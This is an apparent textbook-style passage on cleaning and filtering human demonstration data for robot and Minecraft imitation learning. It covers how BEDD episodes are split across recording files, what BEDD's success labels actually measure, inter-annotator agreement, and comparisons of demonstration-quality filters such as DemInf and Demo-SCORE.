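One attempt at a task may fill several recording files. Before anyone trains a policy or counts successes, someone has to work out where each episode starts and ends, whether the player completed the task and, in longer tasks, which step they were on at each moment.

### Where one episode ends and the next begins

BEDD's recorder started a new video and a new action file every five minutes. FindCave episodes are short enough to fit in one file. Some waterfall and animal pen episodes ran up to three seconds over their five-minute limit and produced an extra, very short file. A house episode can fill three files.

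| Task | Files | Episodes | Extra files |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 5,466 | 0 |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,230 | 4,176 | 54 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,833 | 2,708 | 125 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 1,399 | 778 | 621 |

Treating each file as an episode would badly distort the data for the house task. The average episode length would fall from six and a half minutes to 3 minutes 39 seconds. The share of episodes that players ended by hand would fall from 92% (about 716 of 778) to 51%. Hundreds of "episodes" would begin with a half-built house.

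Every simple rule for rejoining the files failed in some cases. Different episodes sometimes share an identifier in the file name, and the timestamps of consecutive parts aren't always exactly five minutes apart. Pressing Escape can end an episode or just close the inventory. A loading screen normally marks a new episode, but a few episodes have lost their first five minutes, including that screen. Some episodes really do end after exactly five minutes.

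Milani and colleagues therefore combined several clues. They treat two consecutive files as parts of one episode if:

1. the first file is exactly five minutes long,
2. the player did not press Escape in it while the menus were closed, and
3. both file names contain the same identifier.

The team checked the first frame of every resulting video and found an error rate below 1%. This may be less reassuring than it sounds, because if the rate refers to all 13,928 videos, there could be up to 139 mistakes among only about 800 joins.

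Timeouts are a likely source of the remaining errors. A waterfall episode that times out at exactly five minutes contains no Escape press, so it meets the first two conditions. If the player's next episode has the same identifier, the rule joins the two episodes. Cutting files at seven minutes could have avoided this, because no task has a seven-minute time limit.

The game's own clock would also have helped. OpenAI's notes on the *Video PreTraining (VPT)* recordings include a sample action file whose step count starts at 0 while the game's clock reads 6,001. Five minutes is 6,000 steps, so this is probably the second part of a recording. OpenAI stripped the BASALT action files of information that the contest rules did not allow, which may have included the clock.

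A new recorder should create an identifier when the episode starts and write it, along with a part number, into every file. The part numbers would also show when parts are missing, which OpenAI warns can result from upload and network errors.

The BEDD team published a list of episodes with their files, step counts, and tags for whether Escape ended the episode and whether a saving error left it incomplete. Users therefore do not need to apply the rule themselves.

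Labels added later should refer to an episode by its identifier, not its position in a list. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of robots that follow instructions, uses identifiers because converting the data to another format can remove episodes. If episode 12 is removed and the labels go by position, every later episode gets the label of the one before it.

### What a success rate of 95% measures

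BEDD counts an episode as a success if the player ended it by hand instead of dying or running out of time. By this count, players succeeded in 95% of episodes overall: 93% for the cave task, 98% for the waterfall, 95% for the animal pen and 92% for the house. Nobody had to watch the videos to produce these labels, because the recorder had saved the key presses.

The label can mark successes as failures and failures as successes. In one cave episode, the player pressed Escape within two seconds of starting, probably by accident, and the episode counts as a success. A house without a roof would also count if the builder then quit through the menu.

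The 67 cave episodes in which the player kept exploring presumably count as failures, making up more than a sixth of the roughly 380 failures in FindCave. In several waterfall episodes, the player finishes the waterfall and then stares at it for three minutes until time runs out. Whether these labels are wrong depends on what they are used for. The players did find caves and make waterfalls, but their recordings are bad examples of when to stop.

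The 95% is therefore the share of episodes that players ended by hand. It suggests that most contractors understood the end signal and thought they had finished, but it does not measure how many found a cave or how many waterfalls were worth photographing.

To estimate the real success rate, a team can watch a sample of the episodes labelled as successes and a sample of the others. Suppose reviewers find that the player reached a cave in 97% of the hand-ended episodes and 30% of the rest. The corrected rate for FindCave is

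$$0.93 \times 0.97 + 0.07 \times 0.30 \approx 0.92.$$

This is almost the same as the published 93%, yet about one label in twenty is wrong. The two types of error nearly cancel out in the average, but they would still distort a reward model trained on the individual labels.

Automatic success labels for robots can be much worse. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 500 simulated episodes of each of two tasks, transfer and insertion, all flagged as successful. The robot had failed in 238 of the transfer episodes and 159 of the insertion episodes. The simulation varied the objects' position and friction, so these rates do not show how common such errors are in ordinary datasets.

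An operator who watches the robot can give a more detailed label. For *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), a collection of 3,718 recordings of trained policies, the operator marked each attempt as successful, suboptimal (the robot reached the goal but finished poorly) or failed. The team cut successful and suboptimal recordings at the point where the robot completed the task, but failures ran until the operator stopped them. A reward model trained on these recordings could learn to recognise failures by how the videos end, without learning much about the task.

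Definitions of success also differ between datasets. *FailBench* (2026) combines several collections to test whether AI models can judge robot videos. It converted one collection's ratings from 0 to 9 into success or failure by counting 2 and above as success. In another, it counted an episode as a failure if any single frame had an anomaly label. It left out one collection's suboptimal attempts because they were ambiguous. Anyone who merges datasets should keep the original labels alongside any new ones, so that others can define success differently.

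### Screening the recordings

The faults reported in BEDD suggest a series of checks, starting with the cheapest.

| Check | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number of frames with the number of actions | Labels that stop early, missing files | Labels that are all late by the same amount |
| Sort by length within each task | Misclicks, early deaths, players who forgot to stop | Wrong behaviour of ordinary length |
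| Count hand-ended episodes, timeouts and deaths for each contractor | Someone who misunderstood the end signal | Someone who quits without doing the task |
| Count movement keys, right clicks and pauses | Players who left the keyboard or built nothing | Busy players doing the wrong thing |
| Compare video formats across contractors | Differences that viewers can't see but a network might learn | Anything the player did wrong |
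| Watch the extremes | The reasons for unusual values | Faults that leave all the measured values normal |
| Watch a random sample | Common faults of any type | Rare faults |

The first check matters even for data from a well-funded laboratory. A user on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, published a converted set of 5,460 VPT recordings. They contain 30.1 million frames but only 28.2 million matching actions, so 6% of the frames, or about 27 hours of video, have no matching action. Another 1,011 files that the user had selected were no longer available, and 29 action files were invalid.

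The frame check should come before the check for deaths. BEDD recommends using the number of steps to separate timeouts from deaths, since an episode that stops well before the limit implies a death if nobody ended it by hand. In the cave episode whose action labels stop after 20 seconds, counting steps from the labels would wrongly suggest a death.

An unusually short or long episode is worth watching before deciding whether to delete it. The same contractor alias appears on the two-second misclick and on an episode in which the player found a cave and quit in under three seconds. Both would be at the top of a list sorted from shortest to longest, but only the misclick is faulty.

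Checking how each contractor's episodes ended would have exposed the misunderstanding about caves. At the average rate, about 19 of a contractor's roughly 270 cave episodes would have ended in death or a timeout, so a contractor with 67 or more such endings would have stood out.

Milani and colleagues measure activity by counting steps with a movement key pressed, a rough guide to distance, and right clicks, a rough guide to blocks placed. House episodes have around 180 right clicks, while waterfall and animal pen episodes have between 20 and 40. A house episode with five right clicks almost certainly contains no house, but a count of 180 doesn't guarantee one. The longest pause is also worth measuring, because a player who stares at a waterfall for three minutes produces about 3,600 steps in a row with little or no input. Pauses have to be measured before running any program that deletes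 empty steps, such as BEDD's own training example.

The video formats in BEDD also vary. A codec is a method of compressing video. About 88% of the files use the Constrained Baseline profile of the H.264 codec, and most of the rest use High Profile. The team attributes this to differences between the contractors' computers. A network might pick up on compression marks that people cannot see. If all the High Profile files came from two contractors who build unusually large houses, for example, a policy could learn to associate those marks with large houses. A table of codec profiles by contractor, task and outcome can help reveal such patterns. Converting all the videos to one codec makes them easier to process, but it doesn't remove the marks left by the first compression.

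BEDD's team found its odd episodes by sorting the data on various measures and looking at the extremes. The team estimates that these episodes make up less than 1% of the dataset, but this figure covers only faults that show up as extremes. A random sample gives a better estimate. If 300 random episodes contain no faults, the fault rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. At BEDD's average length, 300 episodes last about eight hours. Taking 15 from each of the 20 contractors would also let the reviewer see everyone's work.

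A reviewer can check FindCave episodes more quickly by looking at the last frame before the menu opens to see whether the player is in a cave. At two seconds per frame, reviewing all 5,466 episodes would take about three hours. This would catch the misclick, but not a player who broke the rules by digging down from the surface.

The team believes that the odd episodes would not affect training, but this is doubtful for the 67 cave episodes. Suppose an ordinary player quits three seconds after entering a cave, while the contractor who kept exploring spends a minute of each episode inside caves. The roughly 5,080 hand-ended episodes would then contain about 305,000 steps inside a cave, and the 67 would contain about 80,000. A policy would get about a fifth of its examples of what to do in a cave from the contractor, who never quit there.

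### Task descriptions

BEDD groups its recordings into lists by task. Robot datasets with many tasks usually attach a written instruction to each episode, and vision-language-action models (policies that receive an instruction and camera images) learn to connect the words with the behaviour.

By September 2025, more than 2,200 people had shared over 16,000 datasets in the LeRobot format, according to Cadene and colleagues. The format has a field for a task description, but contributors don't always fill it in properly. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 481 community datasets containing 22,900 episodes. Some had the placeholder "task desc" instead of an instruction, some had a single word such as "Hold" or "Up", and some had nothing.

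The team repaired these descriptions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. They gave it sample frames and the original instruction, and prompted it to write a short sentence about what the robot was doing. Camera names were also inconsistent. A camera called "laptop" might show the view from above, from the side or from the robot's wrist, so people sorted the views by hand.

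*MolmoAct2* (2026) reports similar labels, such as "Test run", and also the opposite problem of too much repetition, with only 104 different instructions for 39,350 episodes in one dataset. Rewriting the instructions with a larger Qwen model raised the number of different ones across all the datasets from 71,121 to 146,485. This increase doesn't show whether the new instructions are more accurate.

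*InstructVLA* (2025) measured the accuracy of GPT-4o's annotations on 100 examples, giving half marks for minor errors. The annotations scored 95.4% when the model received the human instruction and 45.0% when it did not. A model can therefore expand a sound instruction fairly reliably, but it is least reliable on the recordings that most need better labels, such as those labelled "task desc" or not at all. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably do better without a human instruction. Still, asking operators for one accurate sentence while they remember the task takes little effort.

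An instruction can also be clear but not match what the robot does. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recording labelled "Place bottle in box" in which the robot seems to pick the bottle up. The movement itself is fine, so filters for clumsy or failed demonstrations don't remove the recording.

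Their method compares each episode with the others, separately for each camera and for the robot's joint readings. It looks at the labels of the 30 most similar episodes and at the distance to the average episode of each task. From these it calculates a probability $p_m(y)$ for each task $y$ according to source $m$. It then combines the sources and gives more weight to the confident ones:

$$\log p(y) = \sum_m r_m \log p_m(y) + \text{const}, \qquad r_m = 1 - \frac{H(p_m)}{\log C}.$$

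$H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and $C$ is the number of tasks. Suppose there are only two tasks, picking up and placing, and a recording is labelled "place". Something blocks the head camera, so it gives 50% to each task and gets a weight of 0. The wrist camera gives 90% to picking up and gets a weight of 0.53, and the joint readings give 70% and get 0.12. The combined probability of picking up is 78%, so the method flags the label and suggests "pick up".

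Holk and colleagues tested this by giving 30% of the episodes wrong labels. On LIBERO-10, a set of simulated tasks, the method ranked a mislabelled episode above a correctly labelled one 99% of the time. On real recordings with bottles and mugs, it suggested the right replacement label for 97.9% of the errors it caught. Cleaning the labels improved policies most when the scene alone did not show which task to do.

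The method needs a fixed list of tasks with many episodes each, so it can't check free-form descriptions. It also assumes that most labels are right. If an operator confused two labels throughout a project, the similar episodes would contain the same mistake and seem to confirm it.

### Labels for the steps of a task

Long tasks often contain moments that look alike but require different actions. A badly folded T-shirt can look like a crumpled one, so a policy without memory may shake out a shirt it has just folded. Step labels, also called subtask labels, divide an episode into segments such as "flatten the shirt" and "fold the sleeves".

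ABC-130K has such labels for 1,552 hours, or 44% of the data, including every T-shirt episode. Allshire and colleagues trained a small classifier on these labels to recognise the current step and pass its description to the policy. When the robot started with a half-folded shirt, the policy without step descriptions flattened the shirt again in 5 of 10 trials. With descriptions it never did, although the robot ran out of time once. The same approach might help with BEDD's waterfalls, because a policy given the step "find a viewpoint" doesn't have to infer whether it has poured its water yet.

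People can write step labels by hand and check them with software. *Beyond Linear Decodability* gives each step a start frame, an end frame and a description, then automatically checks for gaps, overlaps, missing steps and steps that run past the end of the recording. These checks don't show whether a description is right. Reviewers also view the labels alongside the video and the robot's movements.

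Labelling takes a lot of time. In *SuperSuit* (2026), people needed 37 seconds to divide a crate-stacking demonstration into five steps, or 15 seconds when correcting a computer's proposed division. At those rates, labelling the 1,600 napkin demonstrations from the earlier plan would take about 16 hours by hand or 7 hours with proposals, compared with 20 hours to record them. About 82% of the proposed boundaries were within a second of the corrected time, but this figure excludes boundaries that the computer missed or wrongly added.

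Robots' own signals sometimes make proposals unnecessary. *AGM* (2026) finds the steps of pick-and-place tasks from the opening and closing of the gripper, and ignores a grip that closes on empty air. The software labelled all 194 episodes correctly and placed the moment of picking up within a quarter of a second of an independent visual estimate. This works because each step begins or ends with a grasp, so it may miss steps in a task like folding a napkin, where the grip can stay the same through several steps.

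For such tasks, some teams use large models to add labels after recording. The pipeline in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to list the steps and their approximate times, then refine the boundaries based on nearby frames and changes in the robot's movement, and finally check that the sequence makes sense.

Models are better at naming actions than at finding where they start and end. In *Physical Words* (2026), a GPT model chose labels from a fixed list of actions and matched human labels on 95% of 500 examples. Its mistakes mostly involved incidental movements, such as fingers tapping the table during a pause, which it labelled as a click. *ProcVLM* (2026) reports scores for dividing recordings into steps, where 1 means perfect boundaries. GPT-5.4 scored 0.52, and the paper's own specially trained model scored 0.69, falling to 0.58 on unfamiliar tasks.

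### How far annotators agree

Having two people label the same recordings shows how much the labels depend on who wrote them. The percentage of matching labels is misleading when one answer is very common. Suppose two reviewers each mark 93% of cave episodes as successes and agree on 95% of them. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on $0.93^2 + 0.07^2 \approx 87\%$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

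$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.87}{1 - 0.87} \approx 0.62.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Agreement is high when annotators mark visible events. For *RoboInF* (2026), one annotator marked the moments of contact between objects twice, at least a day apart, and the times differed by 0.05 seconds on average. This shows that the annotator was consistent, but someone else might have defined contact differently. In *ENIGMA-360* (2026), two annotators labelled the steps in 26 videos of industrial work and reached a kappa of 0.92. The same paper cites an average of only 0.57 for Assembly101, an older dataset of assembly tasks, so step labels are not always reliable.

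Annotators agree less when they have to judge how serious something is. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two people reviewed each of 914 clips made to test robot world models, which predict what a robot's actions will lead to. Kappa was 0.74 for whether something went wrong, while a similar measure for its severity was 0.58. Both were lower for clips longer than 80 seconds, at 0.63 and 0.46, and an average house episode in BEDD lasts nearly five times as long as 80 seconds.

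Clear criteria can make quality ratings consistent. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded successful robot attempts as high, medium or low quality, using written definitions for each task that covered hesitation, repeated attempts and dropped objects. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), experts' quality rankings correlated at 0.91 with their colleagues' rankings, but at only 0.53 with a plain label of success or failure.

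More raters also help, up to a point. Eight people rated 800 simulated robot videos for *BOT-Scale* (2026), and the correlation for a single rater was 0.82. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ raters is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1},$$

which gives 0.90 for two raters, 0.93 for three and 0.97 for eight. Most of the benefit comes from the second rater. The videos included many failures, which are easy to tell from successes, so raters would probably agree less on a set of successes alone.

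A vision-language model is not yet a good substitute for the second rater. In *Shades of Success* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B received the same criteria as the human raters, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with their average score.

The formula for averaging assumes that the raters are estimating the same thing and that their differences are noise. This is plausible when they judge a robot's hesitation, but not when they judge a waterfall's beauty. One person may prefer a tall cascade and another a small fall beside a lake, and the video can't show that either is wrong. Averaging their scores would give both waterfalls a middling score that neither person gave. A rule that beautiful waterfalls must be at least ten blocks high would raise agreement, but the labels would then measure height rather than beauty.

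For BuildVillageHouse, it would therefore help to ask annotators separate questions. Two careful people should nearly always agree on whether the player damaged the village and whether the house uses the same materials as its neighbours. If they don't, the team should improve the instructions or the annotators' training. Whether the house suits the village is partly a matter of taste, so the dataset should keep each person's answer with an anonymous identifier instead of the majority view. A user can then train a model on one person's answers or on several people's, and check whether two annotators disagree at random or consistently prefer different houses.

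## Measuring the quality of demonstrations and filtering them

A recording can be complete, successful and correctly labelled, and still make a policy worse. Suppose someone folds a napkin neatly, but their hand trembles on the controls, they stop halfway to think, and they carry the napkin around a glass that isn't in the way. Behaviour cloning copies these flaws along with the fold. They also make the episode longer, which gives the policy more chances to make mistakes.

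Some faults show up only when recordings are compared. If the napkin looks the same but one person starts with the left corner and another with the right, neither has made a mistake, but the policy is trained on two different actions for the same situation. The same happens when a choice depends on something that wasn't recorded, such as the sound of zombies behind a hill that a FindCave player hears.

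### When the average of two good routes is a bad one

Suppose a tree stands between a player and a ledge. Half of the demonstrators turn 30 degrees left to get around it, and the other half turn 30 degrees right. A developer trains a policy that outputs a single angle, with squared error as the loss.

| Policy's angle | Error on left turns | Error on right turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° left | 0 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
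| Straight ahead | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 30° right | 3,600 | 0 | 1,800 |

Suppose demonstrators avoid a tree by turning 30 degrees to the left or right. If they split evenly, the policy with the lowest mean squared error goes straight ahead and hits the tree. If 70% turn right, that policy turns 12 degrees to the right, which may still hit it.

The remedy is a policy that can give probability to several separate actions. A game policy that chooses from a list of mouse movements can already give 50% to each turn. For continuous robot movements, a common choice is a mixture of $K$ bell curves:

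$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(s)\, \mathcal{N}\big(a;\, \mu_k(s), \sigma_k^2(s)\big).$$

One curve can fit the left route and another the right, and the weights $w_k$ give the probability of each. Diffusion policies, which are now common in robotics, start from random numbers and gradually refine them into a movement, so different starting numbers can lead to different routes.

To stay on one route, the policy also needs memory or has to commit to several actions at a time. If the demonstrators split evenly between two routes, the policy has only half of the recordings to learn each one from.

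### One skilled operator or six of mixed skill

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse policies perform when trained on demonstrations from people of mixed skill. Their simulated tasks and recordings, known as robomimic, are still the data most often used to test filters. For each task, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. A second set of 300 came from six operators (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced), who recorded 50 each.

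| Task | Plain cloning, one operator | Plain cloning, six operators | With memory, one operator | With memory, six operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | 95% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a square nut on a rod | 79% | 53% | 84% | 78% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 17% | 11% | 71% | 65% |

Policies trained on the single operator's data did at least as well in every comparison, with a third less data. Adding memory to the policy reduced the difference on the nut task from 26 points to 6. In the policy with memory, Mandlekar and colleagues also replaced the mixture of bell curves with a single output, which cut the success rate by more than half on the hammer task with six operators.

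They then split the six operators' recordings by skill. With 100 nut demonstrations from the two best operators, plain cloning succeeded 59% of the time. Adding 100 from the two worst lowered this to 47%. For the policy with memory, adding the same recordings raised success from 66% to 73%. Whether those 100 recordings should be labelled good or bad therefore depends on which policy is trained on them.

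### Consistent actions and wide coverage

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, define quality in a way that allows for this. Good data, for a given demonstrator and training method, produce a policy that stays in the kinds of situation the demonstrator visits. They prove that

$$D(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\pi^*}) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (T-t)\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi^t}\Big[D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

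$\rho_\pi$ is the distribution of situations the policy reaches, $\rho_{\pi^*}$ is the demonstrator's, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The factor $T-t$ gives early disagreements more weight. In a waterfall episode of 1,680 steps, a disagreement at the first step counts 1,680 times as much as the same disagreement at the last.

Belkhale and colleagues draw two conclusions for collectors. Demonstrators should act consistently, meaning that the actions they take in any one situation should vary little. Their recordings should also cover many situations, but not at the cost of consistency. To measure consistency, the team groups each recorded state with its near neighbours and calculates how far each action lies from the average action in its group:

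$$\text{action variance} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \big(a - \bar{a}_{\text{near } s}\big)^2.$$

The average size of a group, as a share of the dataset, measures coverage. Small groups mean that the recordings are spread widely.

Coverage alone is a poor guide to the quality of demonstrations, as an experiment with a simulated point steering around an obstacle shows. In one set of 10 demonstrations, random pushes from the environment knocked the point off course. In another, the demonstrator's own actions were partly random. Both sets covered a similar range of states, but policies trained on the first succeeded 98% of the time and those trained on the second 79%. The first set recorded the right responses to the pushes, while the second included the demonstrator's random actions as behavior to copy.

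On the nut task with 200 demonstrations, increasing the strength of outside pushes during recording first raised the success rate from 56% to about 70%, then lowered it to 31% as the data became spread too thinly.

But the variance measure failed on robomimic's human recordings. On the nut task, the worst pair of operators had the lowest action variance of the three pairs (0.061, against 0.062 for the best), yet the policy trained on their data succeeded only 2% of the time, against 36% for the best pair. These two operators grasped the nut in different places. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that comparing actions one step at a time misses such differences in strategy. Average demonstration length ranked the pairs correctly, at 190 steps for the best, 250 for the middle and 350 for the worst.

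### Scoring the motion

Motion measures need nothing but the recorded movement. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, use a Fourier transform, which breaks a movement down into waves of different frequencies. They reason that tremors and abrupt corrections add fast waves. For each demonstration $i$, they transform the three coordinates of the robot's hand and add up the squared sizes of all the waves:

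$$W_i = \sum_{d=1}^{3} \sum_{k} |X_{i,d}(k)|^2.$$

They then discard the demonstrations with the highest $W$. Scoring a dataset takes about ten seconds.

For policies that received the objects' exact positions, keeping only the best half of Layman2, a set of recordings by 15 non-experts, raised success from 31% to 86% on the can task and from 44% to 79% on the nut task. The team also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave. A pretrained model succeeded 15% of the time on average when fine-tuned on all of a participant's recordings, and 38% when fine-tuned on only the best 60%.

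But $W$ does not measure smoothness. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, point out that a standard identity, Parseval's theorem, turns the sum over all frequencies into

$$W_i = T_i \sum_t \lVert x_i(t) \rVert^2 = T_i^2 \cdot \overline{\lVert x_i \rVert^2},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of steps and $x_i(t)$ the hand's position. The order of the positions has dropped out. A hand that moves through 0, 1, 2, 3 and one that jerks through 0, 2, 1, 3 both score $4 \times 14 = 56$.

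Within each robomimic task, the average squared position varied by only about 4% between demonstrations, so the ranking depended almost entirely on length. On the nut task, the rank correlation with length was 0.999, and the best-ranked half contained the same 150 demonstrations as the shortest half. Sojib and colleagues had compared $W$ with the distance the hand travelled and with jerk (how abruptly its acceleration changes), but not with duration.

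Their gains may still be real, since beginners' long episodes are full of trial and error. But filtering by episode length alone would probably have given the same gains. The formula is also flawed because it measures distances from the origin of the coordinates. If that is the robot's base, a fold made far from the base scores worse than an identical fold made close to it.

Measures that do respond to jerky movement can still miss wrong actions that are smooth. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, simulated a robot carrying an object and made it open its gripper on the way in 40% of the demonstrations. A smoothness score ranked a good demonstration above a faulty one only 24% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The robot succeeded 36% of the time when trained on all the data and 63% when trained on only the clean demonstrations. Filtering by smoothness gave 27%,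 although with three training runs the drop from 36% could be chance. The best filter, which compared each demonstration's path with its nearest neighbours, gave 48%.

Bedi also tested milder faults, such as tremor and noisy actions. A general outlier detector ranked clean demonstrations above these faulty ones 97% of the time, and the policy trained on its selection did almost as well as one trained on clean data. The same detector performed close to chance on the open gripper. Knocking a hole in a neighbour's wall in a village is a fault like the open gripper, since the player's movements look like ordinary building.

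### Scoring how predictable the actions are

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score the link between what the demonstrator saw and what they did. Their method, DemInf, estimates the mutual information

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S).$$

$H(A)$ measures how varied the actions are overall, and $H(A \mid S)$ how varied they remain once the situation is known. Suppose a napkin lies on the left half of the time and on the right otherwise:

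| Demonstrator | $H(A)$ | $H(A \mid S)$ | $I(S;A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches towards the napkin | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Reaches left or right at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always reaches left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first term is there to penalise the third demonstrator, whose actions are perfectly predictable and useless.

The score also drops when demonstrators act on information that wasn't recorded. If $Z$ is something only the demonstrator knows, then $H(A \mid S) \ge I(A;Z \mid S)$. In the zombie example, players choose left or right based only on the sound, so at least one bit of unpredictability remains at that hill however carefully they play.

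DemInf works as follows:

1. Train two networks that compress each observation, and each short run of actions, into a few numbers.
2. For every step, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, treating two steps as close only if both their observations and their actions are close.
3. Count the steps whose observations lie within that distance ($n_s$) and the steps whose actions do ($n_a$).
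4. Score the step as $-\psi(n_s+1) - \psi(n_a+1)$, where $\psi$ is a function that grows roughly like a logarithm.
5. Average the scores over each demonstration and discard the lowest.

If people act differently when the scene looks the same, the search in step 2 has to go further to find a match in both observation and action. It then takes in many similar observations, which raises $n_s$ and lowers the score. The averaging in step 5 is important because a filter that removed single steps might delete the grasp. In skilled recordings of the nut task, scores were lowest while the gripper closed on the nut, because the exact moment of closing is hard to predict.

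When policies learned from camera images, those trained on the demonstrations DemInf selected beat those trained on all the data by over 10% on robomimic's can task, and DemInf was the only filter tested that improved results on the nut task. The team also tested DemInf on two real-robot tasks, using data that included deliberately poor demonstrations. On one of these, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data did slightly better than training on the half DemInf kept, perhaps because the policy needed more images to learn from.

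DemInf assumes that every demonstration succeeds. It can also favour demonstrations in which the robot stands still, because the robot's next action is then easy to predict. Hejna and colleagues warn that a version for several tasks would have to avoid keeping only the easiest tasks.

### Scoring by the policy's own attempts

The most direct way to find out which demonstrations a policy can use is to run it. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, do this with a method called Demo-SCORE:

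1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving copies at several points during training.
2. Let each copy attempt the task, and label every attempt as a success or failure.
3. Train small classifiers to predict from the robot's state whether an attempt will succeed. Keep the one that works best on the last copy's attempts, which none of them trained on.
4. Average this classifier's prediction $q(s_t)$ over each demonstration, and keep the demonstration if the average exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

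$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(s_t) > \gamma.$$

The threshold is the classifier's average prediction over the attempts used to train it. On the nut task, with mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations, average success rose from 80% to 94%. With only 10 attempts from each of the earlier copies, it was still 92%. On four tasks with a real robot, success rose by 15 to 40 percentage points.

Every demonstration in these tests had succeeded. The filter tended to discard those in which the robot approached a strawberry from above instead of from the side, or gripped a marker pen by the edge of its cap. The policy rarely succeeded with these methods, although people could. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter narrows the range of situations in the data, and recommend using it only in the last stage of training. The filter may also fail if the first policy never completes the task,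 since the classifier then has no successes to learn from.

*CUPID* (2025) uses the policy's attempts differently, by estimating how each demonstration influenced them. Let $I(\tau, r)$ be an estimate of how much more likely the actions in attempt $r$ would become if training gave demonstration $\tau$ slightly more weight. In the version that Xu and colleagues built, the score is

$$\sum_{r \,\in\, \text{successes}} I(\tau, r) \;-\; \sum_{r \,\in\, \text{failures}} I(\tau, r).$$

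A demonstration scores well if it pushed the policy towards the actions the policy took in successful attempts. This is the right quantity in principle, because it concerns the demonstration's effect on the policy rather than how the movement looks, but the estimates were unstable. Xu and colleagues calculated the scores three times, with separately trained policies, and kept the best 75 of 300 demonstrations each time. Any two selections shared about 28 demonstrations, compared with the 19 expected by chance. The three calculations took 36 hours on a graphics processor.

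Filters like these need a trained policy before they can select its training data. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) proposes a score that doesn't require this training run.

### The filters on the same data

Xu and colleagues compared several filters on robomimic's six-operator recordings, with the same policy and the same amount of training for each. They also trained on random selections of the same size. The success rates for the nut task were:

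| Selection | Keep 75 | Keep 150 | Keep 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Lowest spectral score | 66.0% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Lowest jerk | not tested | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| Highest influence score | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Most unusual hand paths | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7%. When the team kept half the data, choosing by length or jerk was clearly better than choosing at random. But no filter was significantly better than using all the data on either of the two tasks they tested fully, though the uncertainty is large enough that gains of a few points remain possible. The elaborate influence score did about as well as sorting by length.

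A result from Xu and colleagues is reason for caution about the whole literature. In an early test, keeping only the shortest 225 demonstrations seemed to raise the success rate from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then tested the same training runs again, changing which saved copy of the policy they reported, how many attempts it made and the random seed for those attempts, and the ten-point gain became a one-point loss. The gains that Hejna and colleagues report on robomimic are about the same size as the gain that disappeared.

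This comparison doesn't include DemInf or Demo-SCORE, but Sojib and colleagues did test DemInf and influence scores against their own spectral score, keeping half of the data each time. On robomimic's nut task, with exact object positions, the success rate was 90% with the spectral score, 89% with DemInf and 77% with influence scores, compared with 87% using all the data. Choosing demonstrations by the operators' known skill gave 85% on this task, but on Layman2 it raised success from 44% to 73%. Filtering therefore seems to help when most of the demonstrators are beginners, and to make little difference when the data are already decent.

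*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) covers DemInf, Demo-SCORE, influence scores and a new measure that selects for variety. Selecting for variety generally beat removing demonstrations at random, but did worse than most of the stronger filters that use the policy's attempts or estimate quality.

### Removing pauses

Many teams also filter within episodes by deleting the steps in which the demonstrator does nothing. Milani and colleagues do this in BEDD's training example, citing OpenAI's results with VPT. This helps because a policy trained on idle steps can get stuck. Suppose a player stands still for 40 steps in front of an unchanging view and then walks on. A policy without memory receives the same image 41 times and learns to stand still with a probability of 40/41. If it always takes the most likely action, it never moves again. If it samples actions from its learned probabilities,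 it waits 40 steps on average, but about one wait in twenty lasts longer than six seconds.

Deleting the pause solves this, and loses nothing if the player was only hesitating. But some pauses are part of the task. A player who has lured a cow to the gate of a pen may have to stand still until it walks in. If those steps are deleted, the data contain no example of waiting, and the policy may shut the gate while the cow is still outside. Similarly, someone folding a napkin may press on the crease for a second without moving their hand, and the pressure makes the fold stay.

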